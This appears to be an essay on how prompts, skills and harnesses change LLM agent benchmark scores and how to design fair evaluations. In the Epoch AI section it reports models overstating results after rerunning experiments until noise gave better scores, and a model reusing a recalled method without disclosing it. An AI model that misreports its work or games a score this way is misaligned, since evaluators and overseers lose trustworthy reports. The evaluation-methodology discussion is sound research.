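The average lift is exactly zero when each row is weighted by how often it occurs. A researcher who sorted many such cells by their bare pass rate would still conclude that the skill helps agents that know little and hurts agents that know a lot. This is regression to the mean, in which a group picked for an extreme score usually scores closer to average the next time.

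Correlations have the same problem, because a lucky bare run raises r0 and therefore lowers the lift. Lega, Cattaneo and Costantini (2022), in *How to Test the Association Between Baseline Performance Level*, demonstrated this for research on brain stimulation. They generated 50 pairs of random numbers to represent people's performance before and after a treatment with no effect. The correlation between the first score and the change was −0.67. When they split the simulated people into low and high performers, the low group improved and the high group declined, both significantly (p = 0.008).

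Medical researchers have made this mistake. According to *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, many trials of blood pressure drugs seemed to show that the drugs worked best in patients with very high blood pressure, but the association disappeared under a more appropriate analysis.

Something similar happens when researchers compare two versions of a language model. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 the same 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times each, with no added context. Among questions that the older model answered correctly at most 20% of the time, 163 clearly improved and none got worse. Among those it answered correctly at least 80% of the time, 105 got worse and none improved.

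The method sharpened this contrast. Cacioli left out questions that both models always got right or both always got wrong, so a question that Llama 3 never got right stayed in only if Llama 3.1 sometimes did. Some of the change was real, though. Llama 3.1 got worse mainly in physics and a newer Qwen model got worse in law, whereas regression to the mean would not concentrate the losses in one subject.

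Coding agents' results vary enough between identical runs that chance can be mistaken for a real effect. *One Run Is Not Enough* (Renor, 2026) ran a small Gemma 4 agent twice on 48 tasks without changing anything, and the outcome changed on nine of them. It then tested a form of added context by putting the agent's latest finding back into the prompt whenever the harness had shortened the conversation. This seemed to add 8.3 points on the first 48 tasks and subtract 10.0 points on 50 new ones. Over all 98 tasks, the difference was −1.0 points.

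In the study of changed Python libraries, 128 programs used functions that had been modified, and GPT-4o mini got seven fewer of them right with documentation than without it. If those programs switched between passing and failing by chance as often as the Gemma agent's tasks did, a gap of seven or more would appear about one time in six even if documentation had no effect.

### The SkillsBench reanalysis

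In November 2026, Zhang and Long published a reanalysis that tried to separate real losses from noise. It covers 8,769 runs by 28 combinations of model and harness on 83 of the benchmark's 87 tasks. Skills raised the average score from 26.5% to 44.1%.

To test each task, they shuffled the labels "with skill" and "without skill" among the runs in each cell, recalculated the lift, and repeated this 100,000 times. Shuffling removes any effect of the skill but keeps the noise, so it shows how large a lift chance alone can produce. They set the significance threshold so that about 10% of the significant results would be false alarms. Thirty tasks showed a significant gain and none a significant loss.

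Thirteen tasks had a negative average lift, but the evidence for each was weak (the lowest p-value was 0.14). The run records came in two batches, and eight of the thirteen tasks appeared in both. Four of those eight had a positive lift in one batch and a negative lift in the other. The batches used different models and harnesses, which may explain some of the reversals.

If skills had no effect, chance would have produced about 368 cells with a negative lift, but the records contain 206. Skills therefore help overall, but a few harmful skills could easily be hidden among many helpful ones.

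In the most informative test, Zhang and Long held out one run per condition in each cell, selected cells using the remaining runs, and then measured the lift in the held-out runs. They repeated this with 2,000 random splits.

| Cells picked for | Lift in the runs used to pick them | Lift in the held-out runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bare score of at least 80% | −20.8 | −0.1 | −4.9 to +4.7 |
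| An apparent loss | −55.6 | −6.9 | −12.9 to −0.7 |

In the cells with a high bare score, almost all of the loss disappeared. Skills added an average of 17.6 points across all cells but nothing in these cells, as we would expect if lift shrinks to zero as agents get better at a task.

A small reversal is still possible, because the interval includes an average loss of almost 5 points. The agents had also qualified for this group based on one or two runs, so some were probably mediocre agents that got lucky. If skills hurt only agents that really know the task, including the lucky ones would make the average loss look smaller.

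The cells with an apparent loss kept part of it, so some skills do real harm. But the harm is hard to identify, since 24% of these cells showed a loss in the held-out runs and 19% showed a gain. This result also doesn't show that the harm falls on agents with strong priors, because the cells were selected for their losses, not for what the agents knew.

Zhang and Long counted runs that timed out without a score as failures. Excluding those runs reduces the number of negative cells from 206 to 169 and changes the lift by more than 5 points on 20 tasks, but the main conclusions stay the same.

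### Rules that only the skill states

Faulty tasks can exaggerate the other half of the pattern, the large gains where agents score low. Three examples are the protein task, the flood task, and the earthquake task with its unstated map projection.

In the protein task, the agent fills in a spreadsheet using formulas. The grading script reads only the stored result of each formula, and Python libraries often write formulas without storing results. The skill includes an instruction to recalculate the sheet before saving it. To check that stored results affected the grade, Zhang and Long graded two versions of a workbook with identical formulas in all 143 formula cells. The version with stored results passed all six tests, and the version without them passed three.

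The flood task doesn't define what counts as a flood. The skill specifies which official flood level to use and defines a flood day as one whose highest reading reaches that level.

Agents averaged 4.5% on the three tasks without the skills and 73.0% with them. A researcher who used the pass rate without skills to measure prior knowledge would rank these tasks among those agents know least about, but an agent could fail them however much it knew about spreadsheets and floods. The three tasks make up 4% of the cells but account for 17% of the total lift. Excluding these tasks lowers the average lift from 17.6 to 15.3 points, so most of the benefit of skills remains.

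The condition without skills was not always free of them either, because OpenHands, the harness used for most of the runs, comes with its own. The benchmark's maintainers extracted the opening prompts of six OpenHands runs from this condition, and four of those prompts listed 48 built-in skills.

### Withholding skills from agents that do well

If skills hurt agents that already do well, withholding them from those agents should raise the average score. Zhang and Long tested several rules for deciding when to withhold a skill. They first replayed each rule on the recorded runs, using the score with the skill where the rule would load it and the score without it otherwise. They then repeated the replay with shuffled labels and scored each rule on held-out runs. The table shows points gained or lost compared with always loading the skill.

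| Rule | Replay | Replay with shuffled labels | Held-out runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the skill if the bare score is at least 80% | +2.7 | +3.5 | 0.0 |
| Load the skill if a statistical model predicts a gain | +2.8 | +6.1 | −0.1 |
| Use whichever condition scored higher | +5.5 | +9.5 | −1.7 |

None of the rules helped on held-out runs, and picking the higher-scoring condition did significant harm. The rules look useful in the replay, but they look even better on shuffled data, where the skills have no effect.

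The false gain arises because the first rule uses the same three runs to decide whether to withhold the skill and to score the agent. If the agent with a 70% chance of success happens to succeed in all three runs, the rule withholds the skill and scores the agent at 100%, which is 30 points above its real rate. This happens 34% of the time, which adds about 10 points to the average for such a task. The false gain is probably larger on shuffled data than on real data, where skills usually help and withholding them lowers the success rate.

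A similar artefact affects predictions of which cells will show a loss. The statistical model scored 0.88 on this task, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But checking only whether a cell's bare score was above zero achieved 0.85, because a cell that starts at zero cannot show a loss. Among cells where a loss was possible, the model scored only 0.55 on tasks it had not seen before.

Using skills selectively can raise scores when the selection is based on results from other tasks. Xu and colleagues predicted whether a skill would help on a task from the skill's effect on the most similar other tasks. On medical calculations, GLM-5.3-Flash scored 78.4% without skills, 83.3% with skills on every task, and 88.3% with skills only where the method predicted a gain. Because each prediction left out the task's own results, reusing lucky runs cannot explain the improvement, so the skills probably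 did lower success on some kinds of calculation. On the coding benchmark BigCodeBench, however, all three models scored 3.5 to 4.0 points lower with selective use than with skills on every task.

### Measuring the bare model on other tasks

To find which skills a model no longer needs, *Beyond Gain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses new tasks instead of reusing the same noisy baseline. For each skill, a second model wrote a task that stated a goal but left out the knowledge the skill teaches, and the model under test attempted it without the skill. The released dataset covers 1,251 skills and four open models.

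They argue that lift is a poor guide to what a model knows, because it is zero both when the model succeeds either way and when it fails either way. For their main model, Qwen3.6-27B, 82 skills had a perfect score in both conditions and 18 scored zero in both. A published rule that discards skills with a lift near zero would have removed more than half of the skills whose tasks the model failed either way.

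A high score without the skill is ambiguous too, because the task may be easy. Wang and colleagues therefore trusted a high score only if the skill had helped at least one other model on the same task. Only 53% of the tasks with a score of at least 0.8 passed this check.

They also wrote a second task for some of the skills to check whether the measurements would replicate. Scores without the skill correlated at 0.41 between the two tasks, but lifts correlated at only 0.15, so a skill's lift on one task is a weak predictor of its lift on another. This is partly because lift is the score with the skill minus the score without it. Some skills have easier tasks than others in both conditions, and the subtraction removes these stable differences, leaving mostly noise.

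The correlation between the bare score and the lift was −0.67, the same figure that Lega and colleagues got from random numbers. Wang and colleagues calculate that if the two conditions were unrelated, the correlation in their data would have been −0.77 simply because the bare score is used in both measures. The observed correlation is therefore no evidence that skills help less where the model knows more.

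Their counts contain some evidence on whether skills hurt a capable model. Qwen3.6-27B scored at least 0.8 without the skill on 223 of the trusted tasks. Adding the skill raised the score by at least 0.1 on 39 of these, lowered it by at least that much on 24, and changed it by less on the other 160. Gains were more common even though regression to the mean and the ceiling both bias this group towards losses, which suggests that the skills did not hurt the model overall. However, every one of these tasks had been chosen because the skill helped some other model.

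Wang and colleagues also tested the effect of deleting seemingly unnecessary skills from *SkillsBench*. They wrote new tasks based on the benchmark's skills, used them to identify 18 skills that Qwen3.6-27B seemed not to need, and reran the benchmark without them. If those skills had been hurting the model, its score should have risen. It rose by 0.2 points, with an interval from a fall of 2.4 to a rise of 2.7. Deleting every skill lowered the score by 19.1 points.

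The small change is less conclusive than it looks, because only 17 of the 81 tasks had used a deleted skill. When the change is spread over only those 17 tasks, its interval runs from a rise of about 13 points to a fall of about 11.

### Points or odds

Even with perfect measurements, whether context helps less on familiar tasks can depend on the scale used to measure the gain. Suppose documentation raises the pass rate from 10% to 20% on unfamiliar tasks and from 90% to 95% on familiar ones. In percentage points, the first gain is twice as large. In log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of passing, the gains are nearly equal, at 0.81 and 0.75.

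Both scales are valid. Percentage points show how many more tasks the model will solve, which is what most users care about. Log-odds better reflect how much evidence the context supplied, at least in the Bayesian account of prompts. *SkillsBench* also reports the share of failures that the skills eliminate. By this measure, GPT-5.5 in Codex benefited more than DeepSeek V4 Pro (37% against 32%), although it gained fewer percentage points (19.7 against 23.2).

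Scoring rules can have an even larger effect. In *SkillForgeBench*, stronger models gained more than weaker ones only when an agent had to meet every requirement of a task to get credit. Under that rule, Claude Opus 4.8 gained 19.2 points and Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 5.8.

All-or-nothing scoring can make a skill seem far more useful to a stronger model than to a weaker one, even if it improves both equally on each requirement. Suppose a task has ten independent requirements and a skill raises the chance of meeting each one by 6 points. A model that goes from 70% to 76% on each requirement will complete the whole task 6% of the time instead of 3%. A model that goes from 90% to 96% will complete it 66% of the time instead of 35%.

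The hypothesis that context's effect changes sign is less sensitive to the choice of scale than the claim that lift merely shrinks. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* explains that rescaling can remove an interaction only if the lines on its graph don't cross. If context raises one pass rate and lowers another, it does so on any scale that keeps the scores in order.

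An average effect can change sign depending on the scale used to measure it. If context raises the pass rate on one task from 50% to 60% and lowers it on another from 99% to 95%, the average change is +3 in percentage points but −0.62 in log-odds, because the fall from 99% to 95% is a large change in odds. *A shape-constrained regression and wild bootstrap framework for reproducible drug synergy testing* recommends reporting results on at least two scales when it is unclear which one is right, which would also be sensible for studies of prompts.

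### What a sound test needs

A convincing test would have to measure prior knowledge separately from lift. Researchers could sort tasks by programming language, or by the results of bare runs that they then leave out of the lift calculation. Better still, they could test the model on several other tasks that need the same knowledge. Wang and colleagues estimate that running three different tasks once each would misjudge 11.4% of skills, compared with 16.1% for running one task three times. Researchers would also have to measure each model separately, since results from the four models in Wang and colleagues' study led to contradictory verdicts on 37% of skills.

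The experiment would then compare bare and rich prompts at both levels of prior knowledge. The added context must be equally accurate and relevant at both levels, for example a manual and three solved problems for each language. The bare prompt must include every requirement the tests check. A third condition, with irrelevant text of the same length as the added context, would show whether a loss comes from the content or the extra length.

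The tasks should allow pass rates to either rise or fall when context is added. Without added context, the rates should be perhaps 10–20% where the model's prior is shallow and 80–90% where it is strong. This range also avoids 0% and 100%, where log-odds are infinite. To support the hypothesis, the results must show a gain at one level of prior and a loss at the other, and the loss must appear in runs that were not used to choose the tasks.

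Separating a real effect from a statistical artefact takes many runs. Zhang and Long calculate that with three runs per condition, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting an average loss of about 24 points on a task. With ten runs per condition, they have the same chance of detecting a loss of about 13 points. Both figures assume that researchers pool 18 combinations of model and harness. For a single agent on a single task, detecting a loss of 13 points would take about 180 runs per condition.

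Pooling many tasks with similar priors is more practical. By the same standard, detecting the 25-point gain in Befunge-98 from the earlier invented example would take about 40 runs per condition, while detecting the 8-point loss in Python would take about 230. Researchers who ran only enough to detect the gain would usually miss the loss and conclude that lift shrinks without becoming negative.

Researchers who cannot do new runs can partly correct old results. Lega and colleagues describe a method by Oldham that compares the change with the average of the two scores instead of with the baseline. This method assumes that scores are equally noisy in both conditions, which is generally not true of pass rates because they are noisiest near 50% and hardly vary near 0% or 100%. Blomqvist's method subtracts the expected effect of noise, but it needs a separate estimate of the baseline's noise.

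No known published study meets all of these conditions. Sharma and Chopra compared familiar and unfamiliar languages, but nearly all the scores were close to 0% or 100%. Zhang and Long's held-out analysis has plenty of cells, but they judged each agent's prior from one or two runs, and the quality of the skills varied from task to task. Wang and colleagues' deletion experiment comes closest, because they measured the model's knowledge on separate tasks and ran each affected benchmark task at least five times. But with only 17 affected tasks, the experiment could easily have missed an 8-point loss like the one in the invented example.

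## Choosing prompts when evaluating models

Most people evaluate a model to get a score, not to test a hypothesis about prompts, but they still have to choose a prompt. No experiment has settled whether accurate context harms models on familiar tasks, so there is no general rule for which prompt is best. The choice depends on how they will use the score.

### What the score is for

A safety tester wants to know the most a model can do, for example whether it could help someone write malicious software. The serious mistake is to underestimate the model, so the tester should give it whatever a determined user could, such as documentation, tools and repeated attempts. A low score from a single plain prompt is weak evidence that the model lacks an ability, because someone else may find a better prompt.

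A company that wants to know how well its coding assistant serves customers should test it with a sample of their real requests, using the product's own system prompt and tools. Many customers write short, vague requests, so carefully tuned prompts would overstate how well the assistant works for them.

To rank models for someone choosing between them, an evaluator can give every model the same prompt, which is simple but may suit one model better than another. The evaluator can instead look for the best prompt for each model, but then the scores also depend on how hard the evaluator looked.

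### How two models can swap places

Suppose a team is choosing a model for a project that uses a recently released library. It tests two models on 100 tasks: 60 in everyday Python and 40 that need the library. Model A learned the library in training. Model B's training ended before the library came out, but B is the better programmer. The rich prompt adds the library's manual to the bare prompt. The table uses invented numbers to show how many tasks each model solves.

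| Tasks | A, bare | A, rich | B, bare | B, rich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday Python (60) | 48 | 48 | 54 | 54 |
| New library (40) | 30 | 32 | 4 | 34 |
| Total | 78 | 80 | 58 | 88 |

Model A leads model B by 20 tasks with the bare prompt and trails it by 8 with the rich one. Both rankings are correct, so the team should choose B if its developers will give the model the manual and A if they won't.

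The manual helps both models in this example. Two models swap places whenever the trailing model's lift exceeds the leader's by more than the leader's original lead. Here the trailing model's lift is 30 points and the leader's is 2, and the 28-point difference is larger than the 20-point lead. Rankings can therefore depend on the prompt even if lift never becomes negative and only shrinks as prior knowledge grows.

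With the bare prompt, the ranking also depends on the mix of tasks, and B would lead if fewer than about 13% of them used the library. With the manual, B leads for any mix.

The ranking of real models can also change with the prompt. In the earlier Java experiments, the largest Qwen model beat the smallest without solved examples but fell far behind it with three fixed examples. Imitation probably caused the reversal, but an evaluator who had used only the prompt with examples would have picked the wrong model for most purposes.

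### How much elicitation can change a score

Some of the largest measured effects come from ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test unrelated to writing code. The model plays simple puzzle games without being told the rules or the goal. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% after OpenAI changed two settings.

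The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long conversations instead of cutting them, the model scored about three times as high while generating about a sixth as much text.

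The test's organisers now use both kinds of harness. The next table gives GPT-6 Astra's results on non-public games, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard harness keeps only the notes that the model selects to carry forward, while the adapted one keeps the model's reasoning and summarises long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Adapted harness | Cost |
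|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The best scores with the two harnesses differ by 37 points. The harness also affects what an evaluator would conclude about reasoning effort, which greatly changes scores with the standard harness but hardly changes them with the adapted one, where every score is near the maximum. GPT-6.2 Astra later scored 70.3% with the standard harness, and Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that it scored 100% with the adapted one.

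The only thing the adapted harness adds is access to the model's own earlier thinking. Neither harness gives the model any facts about the games, so this gap is due entirely to elicitation.

General advice can also have a large effect. In experiments from June 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had to write instructions that would make a smaller model produce poems that a hidden judge would like. It could have sample poems scored only a limited number of times. Its final score roughly doubled at every budget when it received general advice and the harness regularly replaced it with a fresh agent that had a summary of the work so far.

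The prompt included advice to keep trying very different ideas and compare them carefully, along with a statement that a nearly perfect score was possible. For GPT-5.5, that statement alone raised the score from 0.133 to 0.412 at a budget of 1,000 scored poems. Just telling Opus to keep working was less effective. In 13 of 15 such runs at the largest budget, it wrote that it had run out of ideas or could not improve, and on average it had more than half of its budget left.

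Telling the agent that a nearly perfect score is possible, though, gave it a fact about the task that it could not have known from training. Part of the gain therefore came from a hint. An evaluator should not expect the same improvement on open problems, because nobody could truthfully give an agent that assurance about them.

### A different prompt for each model

If models respond differently to the same prompt, a fair ranking might need a different prompt for each one. Santana Junior and colleagues compared prompting techniques across four models and found some evidence for this. Three open models (from DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama) mostly did best with the same techniques, while OpenAI's o3-mini often did best with different ones.

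The open models were most accurate at deciding whether a piece of code contained a defect when prompted to break the problem into parts and analyse each in turn. On the same task, o3-mini, which already reasons before it answers, did best when assigned a role. In bug fixing, the three open models did best with examples they had generated themselves, and o3-mini did best with a plain instruction.

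Choosing the technique with the best average would favour the open models, because they were three of the four models. But the bug-fixing scores measure only similarity to a reference, and the averages across models don't show whether the ranking of any two models would reverse if each had its own best prompt.

### Whether prompting techniques age

A prompt tuned for an older model may not suit a newer one. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) compared three pairs of older and newer models on 195 Python functions from real projects. Each model attempted every function three times with each prompt.

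One prompt added two input-output examples, and another asked the model to reason step by step. A "contrastive" prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and added two correct explanations and two wrong ones. The paper reports gains relative to the number of tasks solved without help, so solving 91 tasks instead of 82 counts as an 11% gain. The table shows these gains as lift in percentage points, averaged over the three runs.

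| Older model → newer model | Bare pass rate | Lift from examples | Lift from step-by-step reasoning | Lift from contrastive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo → GPT-4o | 41.9% → 42.4% | +4.3 → +1.2 | −0.5 → −0.9 | +3.4 → +3.9 |
| Qwen2 7B → Qwen2.5 7B | 36.9% → 37.3% | −2.1 → +0.9 | −1.2 → −0.5 | −1.9 → +2.4 |
| Mistral 7B → Mistral Large | 34.7% → 40.7% | +3.8 → +4.8 | +3.4 → −1.5 | +2.2 → +5.0 |

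Rudyk and colleagues conclude that the effects of prompting techniques change differently in each model family as newer versions replace older ones. Examples helped GPT-4o less than GPT-3.5, while the newer Qwen model gained from examples that had hurt the older one. The instruction to reason step by step is the only technique in the table that helped an older model but hurt its newer version, and this happened only with Mistral.

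Mistral Large has about 18 times as many parameters as Mistral 7B, so the apparent reversal between them is hardly a change between versions of the same model. The drop in lift between the two GPT models is hard to attribute to greater prior knowledge, because their bare pass rates were almost the same. The drop may also be chance variation, since it is no larger than the 3-point spread across GPT-4o's three runs with examples in the prompt, which solved 88, 85 and 82 tasks.

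The choice of prompt also affected how the models ranked. GPT-4o solved one more task than GPT-3.5 with the bare prompt and five fewer with examples, on average. All six models are now old, so the results are more useful as a warning that the prompt can change a ranking than as a guide to current models.

Rudyk and colleagues cite a comparison by Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) that points to one reason some prompting techniques lose their value. GPT-4o still benefited from structured prompts, but o1-mini, an early reasoning model, often did as well or better with a simple request. Training had already taught o1-mini to reason before answering, so telling it to do so was redundant.

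Facts in a prompt will probably stay useful longer than advice on how to think, because a fact becomes redundant only once the model has learned it. Even recent models, which reason far better than o1-mini, benefited from the scientific background in *SciCode*.

### Tests of invention

Some evaluations test whether a model can discover something new. A model that learned the answer in training can score well on them without discovering anything, even if the prompt contains no hints.

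This happened in a 2026 test by the research group Epoch AI, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had to develop a better method for training a language model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access. The baseline was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced SDPO.

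Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, after an adjustment for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both write-ups overstated the methods' success, because the models had repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score.

Newer models came out before Epoch AI finished its write-up, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score. It never mentioned SDPO in its submission, but it had searched the starting code for that name and based its method on a partial reimplementation of SDPO. Its score therefore doesn't show that it was better than Sol at inventing methods, because it had mostly recalled the answer.

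However, no model matched the original result, whether it had memorised the paper or received it in the prompt. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments, and Fable 5 fell short even when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. Sol's low score may therefore partly reflect trouble implementing ideas, as well as coming up with them. Including the paper in the prompt helps separate the two, but it tests implementation rather than invention.

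Evaluators can test invention with questions from unpublished work, which models are unlikely to have seen. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They completed all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. Once the papers are public, later models may learn from them, so evaluators cannot reuse the same questions indefinitely.

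Poor elicitation could also have explained this failure. According to Research & Development World, two thirds of the coauthors surveyed beforehand said a failed run might be due to the scaffold. The team therefore repeated one experiment in a different scaffold, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, and saw nearly all the same kinds of failure. Though only one experiment was repeated, it shows that evaluators can check whether poor elicitation caused a failure instead of assuming it did.

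### Guidance for capability tests

Organisations that test for dangerous capabilities usually recommend strong elicitation, as the UK AI Security Institute does in its protocol for elicitation experiments. METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an example protocol for testing whether an agent could pose risks by acting autonomously. METR suggests that the accompanying guidelines on elicitation could help with any evaluation that depends on a model's capabilities.

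These guidelines set priorities for approximating an agent's full potential and recommend checks on whether an evaluation is valid. METR also outlines research that could inform a "safety margin", an allowance for improvements people make to an agent after the test. The margin is necessary because the model may later get better tools or instructions even if its weights stay the same.

A single margin probably wouldn't suit all tasks. The right skills greatly raised scores on *SkillCenter*'s questions about obscure experimental details, but in the held-out analysis of *SkillsBench*, skills added nothing on average for agents that already did well. A low score therefore needs a much larger margin when the task depends on obscure facts than when the model has all the facts and still fails.

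OpenAI recommends comparing models with the settings its own products use, including retained reasoning and summaries of long conversations. This is good advice for anyone who wants to know what users of those products will get, though OpenAI has an interest in giving it because those settings raise its scores.

The recommendation is less convincing for ranking models from different companies, because each company could propose the setup where its own model does best. The opening of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives the 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3 without the 62.7% from the standard harness.

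ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models under the same minimal conditions, and the adapted harness to measure how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. It now reports both and explains the difference next to the results on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, so readers can choose the score that suits their purpose.

### The costs of trying harder

The case for maximum elicitation is strong in safety tests, because a tester who tries only one plain prompt may declare a model safe when a manual and a better harness would have shown that it isn't. But maximum elicitation can also make a score misleading.

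Evaluators can overfit the prompt to the test. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of solving each of 100 tasks with any of ten prompts. The ten scores will still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 4.6 points, and the highest will average about 77%. Reporting only the highest score would therefore overstate the model's performance by about 7 points. The revised descriptions in PartialOrderEval have a related bias.

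The remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of tasks and report the score on another. This doesn't prevent strong elicitation, since the evaluator can still try as many prompts as the budget allows.

A richer prompt can also leak the answer. A safety test can fairly include a library's documentation, because anyone can download it, but not documentation that contains the missing line of the reference solution. Evaluators can check whether a person in the situation the test represents would have the same information. An attacker may have a manual and a way to run code, but will not have the grading script. The rules that the tests enforce still belong in every prompt.

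Finally, heavy tuning makes scores hard to compare, and results can be hard to reproduce even without it. Rudyk and colleagues repeated part of an experiment by Khojah and colleagues with the same model, GPT-4o, and the same tasks. The next table shows both sets of results for the 195 tasks that Rudyk and colleagues kept.

| Prompt | Khojah and colleagues | Rudyk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 47.7% | 42.3% |
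| Two examples | 51.6% | 43.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 47.2% | 41.0% |

The scores differ by 5 to 8 points between the two experiments, more than any of these prompts changed the score within either one. The examples raised the score by 3.9 points in the original and 1.3 in the replication. The cause is unclear. Anyone comparing one team's score with the other's would have mistaken the difference between experiments for an effect of the prompt or the model.

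Comparisons with people have the same problem. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness that let it write and run code, and Astra built its own planning and search tools for the games. The human players had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

Elicitation need not be expensive, since the adapted harness cost less than the standard one at every level of reasoning effort. Choosing a prompt for each task can also save money, even when it hardly raises the score. Rudyk and colleagues cite Wang, DaghighFarsoodeh and Pham (2024), who predicted how complex each program would be and chose a prompting technique accordingly. This improved the pass rate by 1.9% and cut token use by 74.8%.

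When the purpose is to rank models, the fairest compromise is to give every model the same basic prompt and then put the same effort into finding a better one for each, for example by trying the same number of prompts on the same practice tasks. Without such a limit, the developer with the most time to work on prompts has an advantage unrelated to the model.

### What to report

An evaluator should report scores under both a bare and a rich prompt, separately for familiar and unfamiliar tasks. A single average would hide the difference between Model A and Model B in the invented example. A report on Model B might look like this.

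| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Choosing a model for developers who will supply the manual |
| Bare prompt | The task, the output format and every rule the tests enforce |
| Rich prompt | The bare prompt plus the library's manual |
| Everyday Python, 60 tasks | 90% bare, 90% rich |
| New library, 40 tasks | 10% bare, 85% rich |
| Evidence of prior knowledge | Training ended before the library's release; 8% on 25 other library tasks without the manual |
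| Choice of prompt | Five wordings for each model, tested on 30 separate tasks |
| Runs | Ten per task with each prompt, with the variation between runs |
| Setup | Model version, test dates, harness, tools, reasoning effort, token limit and treatment of long conversations |

The evaluator should publish the full text of both prompts and the result of every run. Other researchers can then recalculate the ranking for a different mix of tasks or check whether the added context hurt the model on the tasks it already knew.

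Testing with both prompts takes twice as many runs as testing with one. Evaluators who can use only one should choose the rich prompt to look for dangerous capabilities and the customers' own requests to test a product. To rank models, they should use the prompt that future users are most likely to write. They should state which prompt produced any score they publish.
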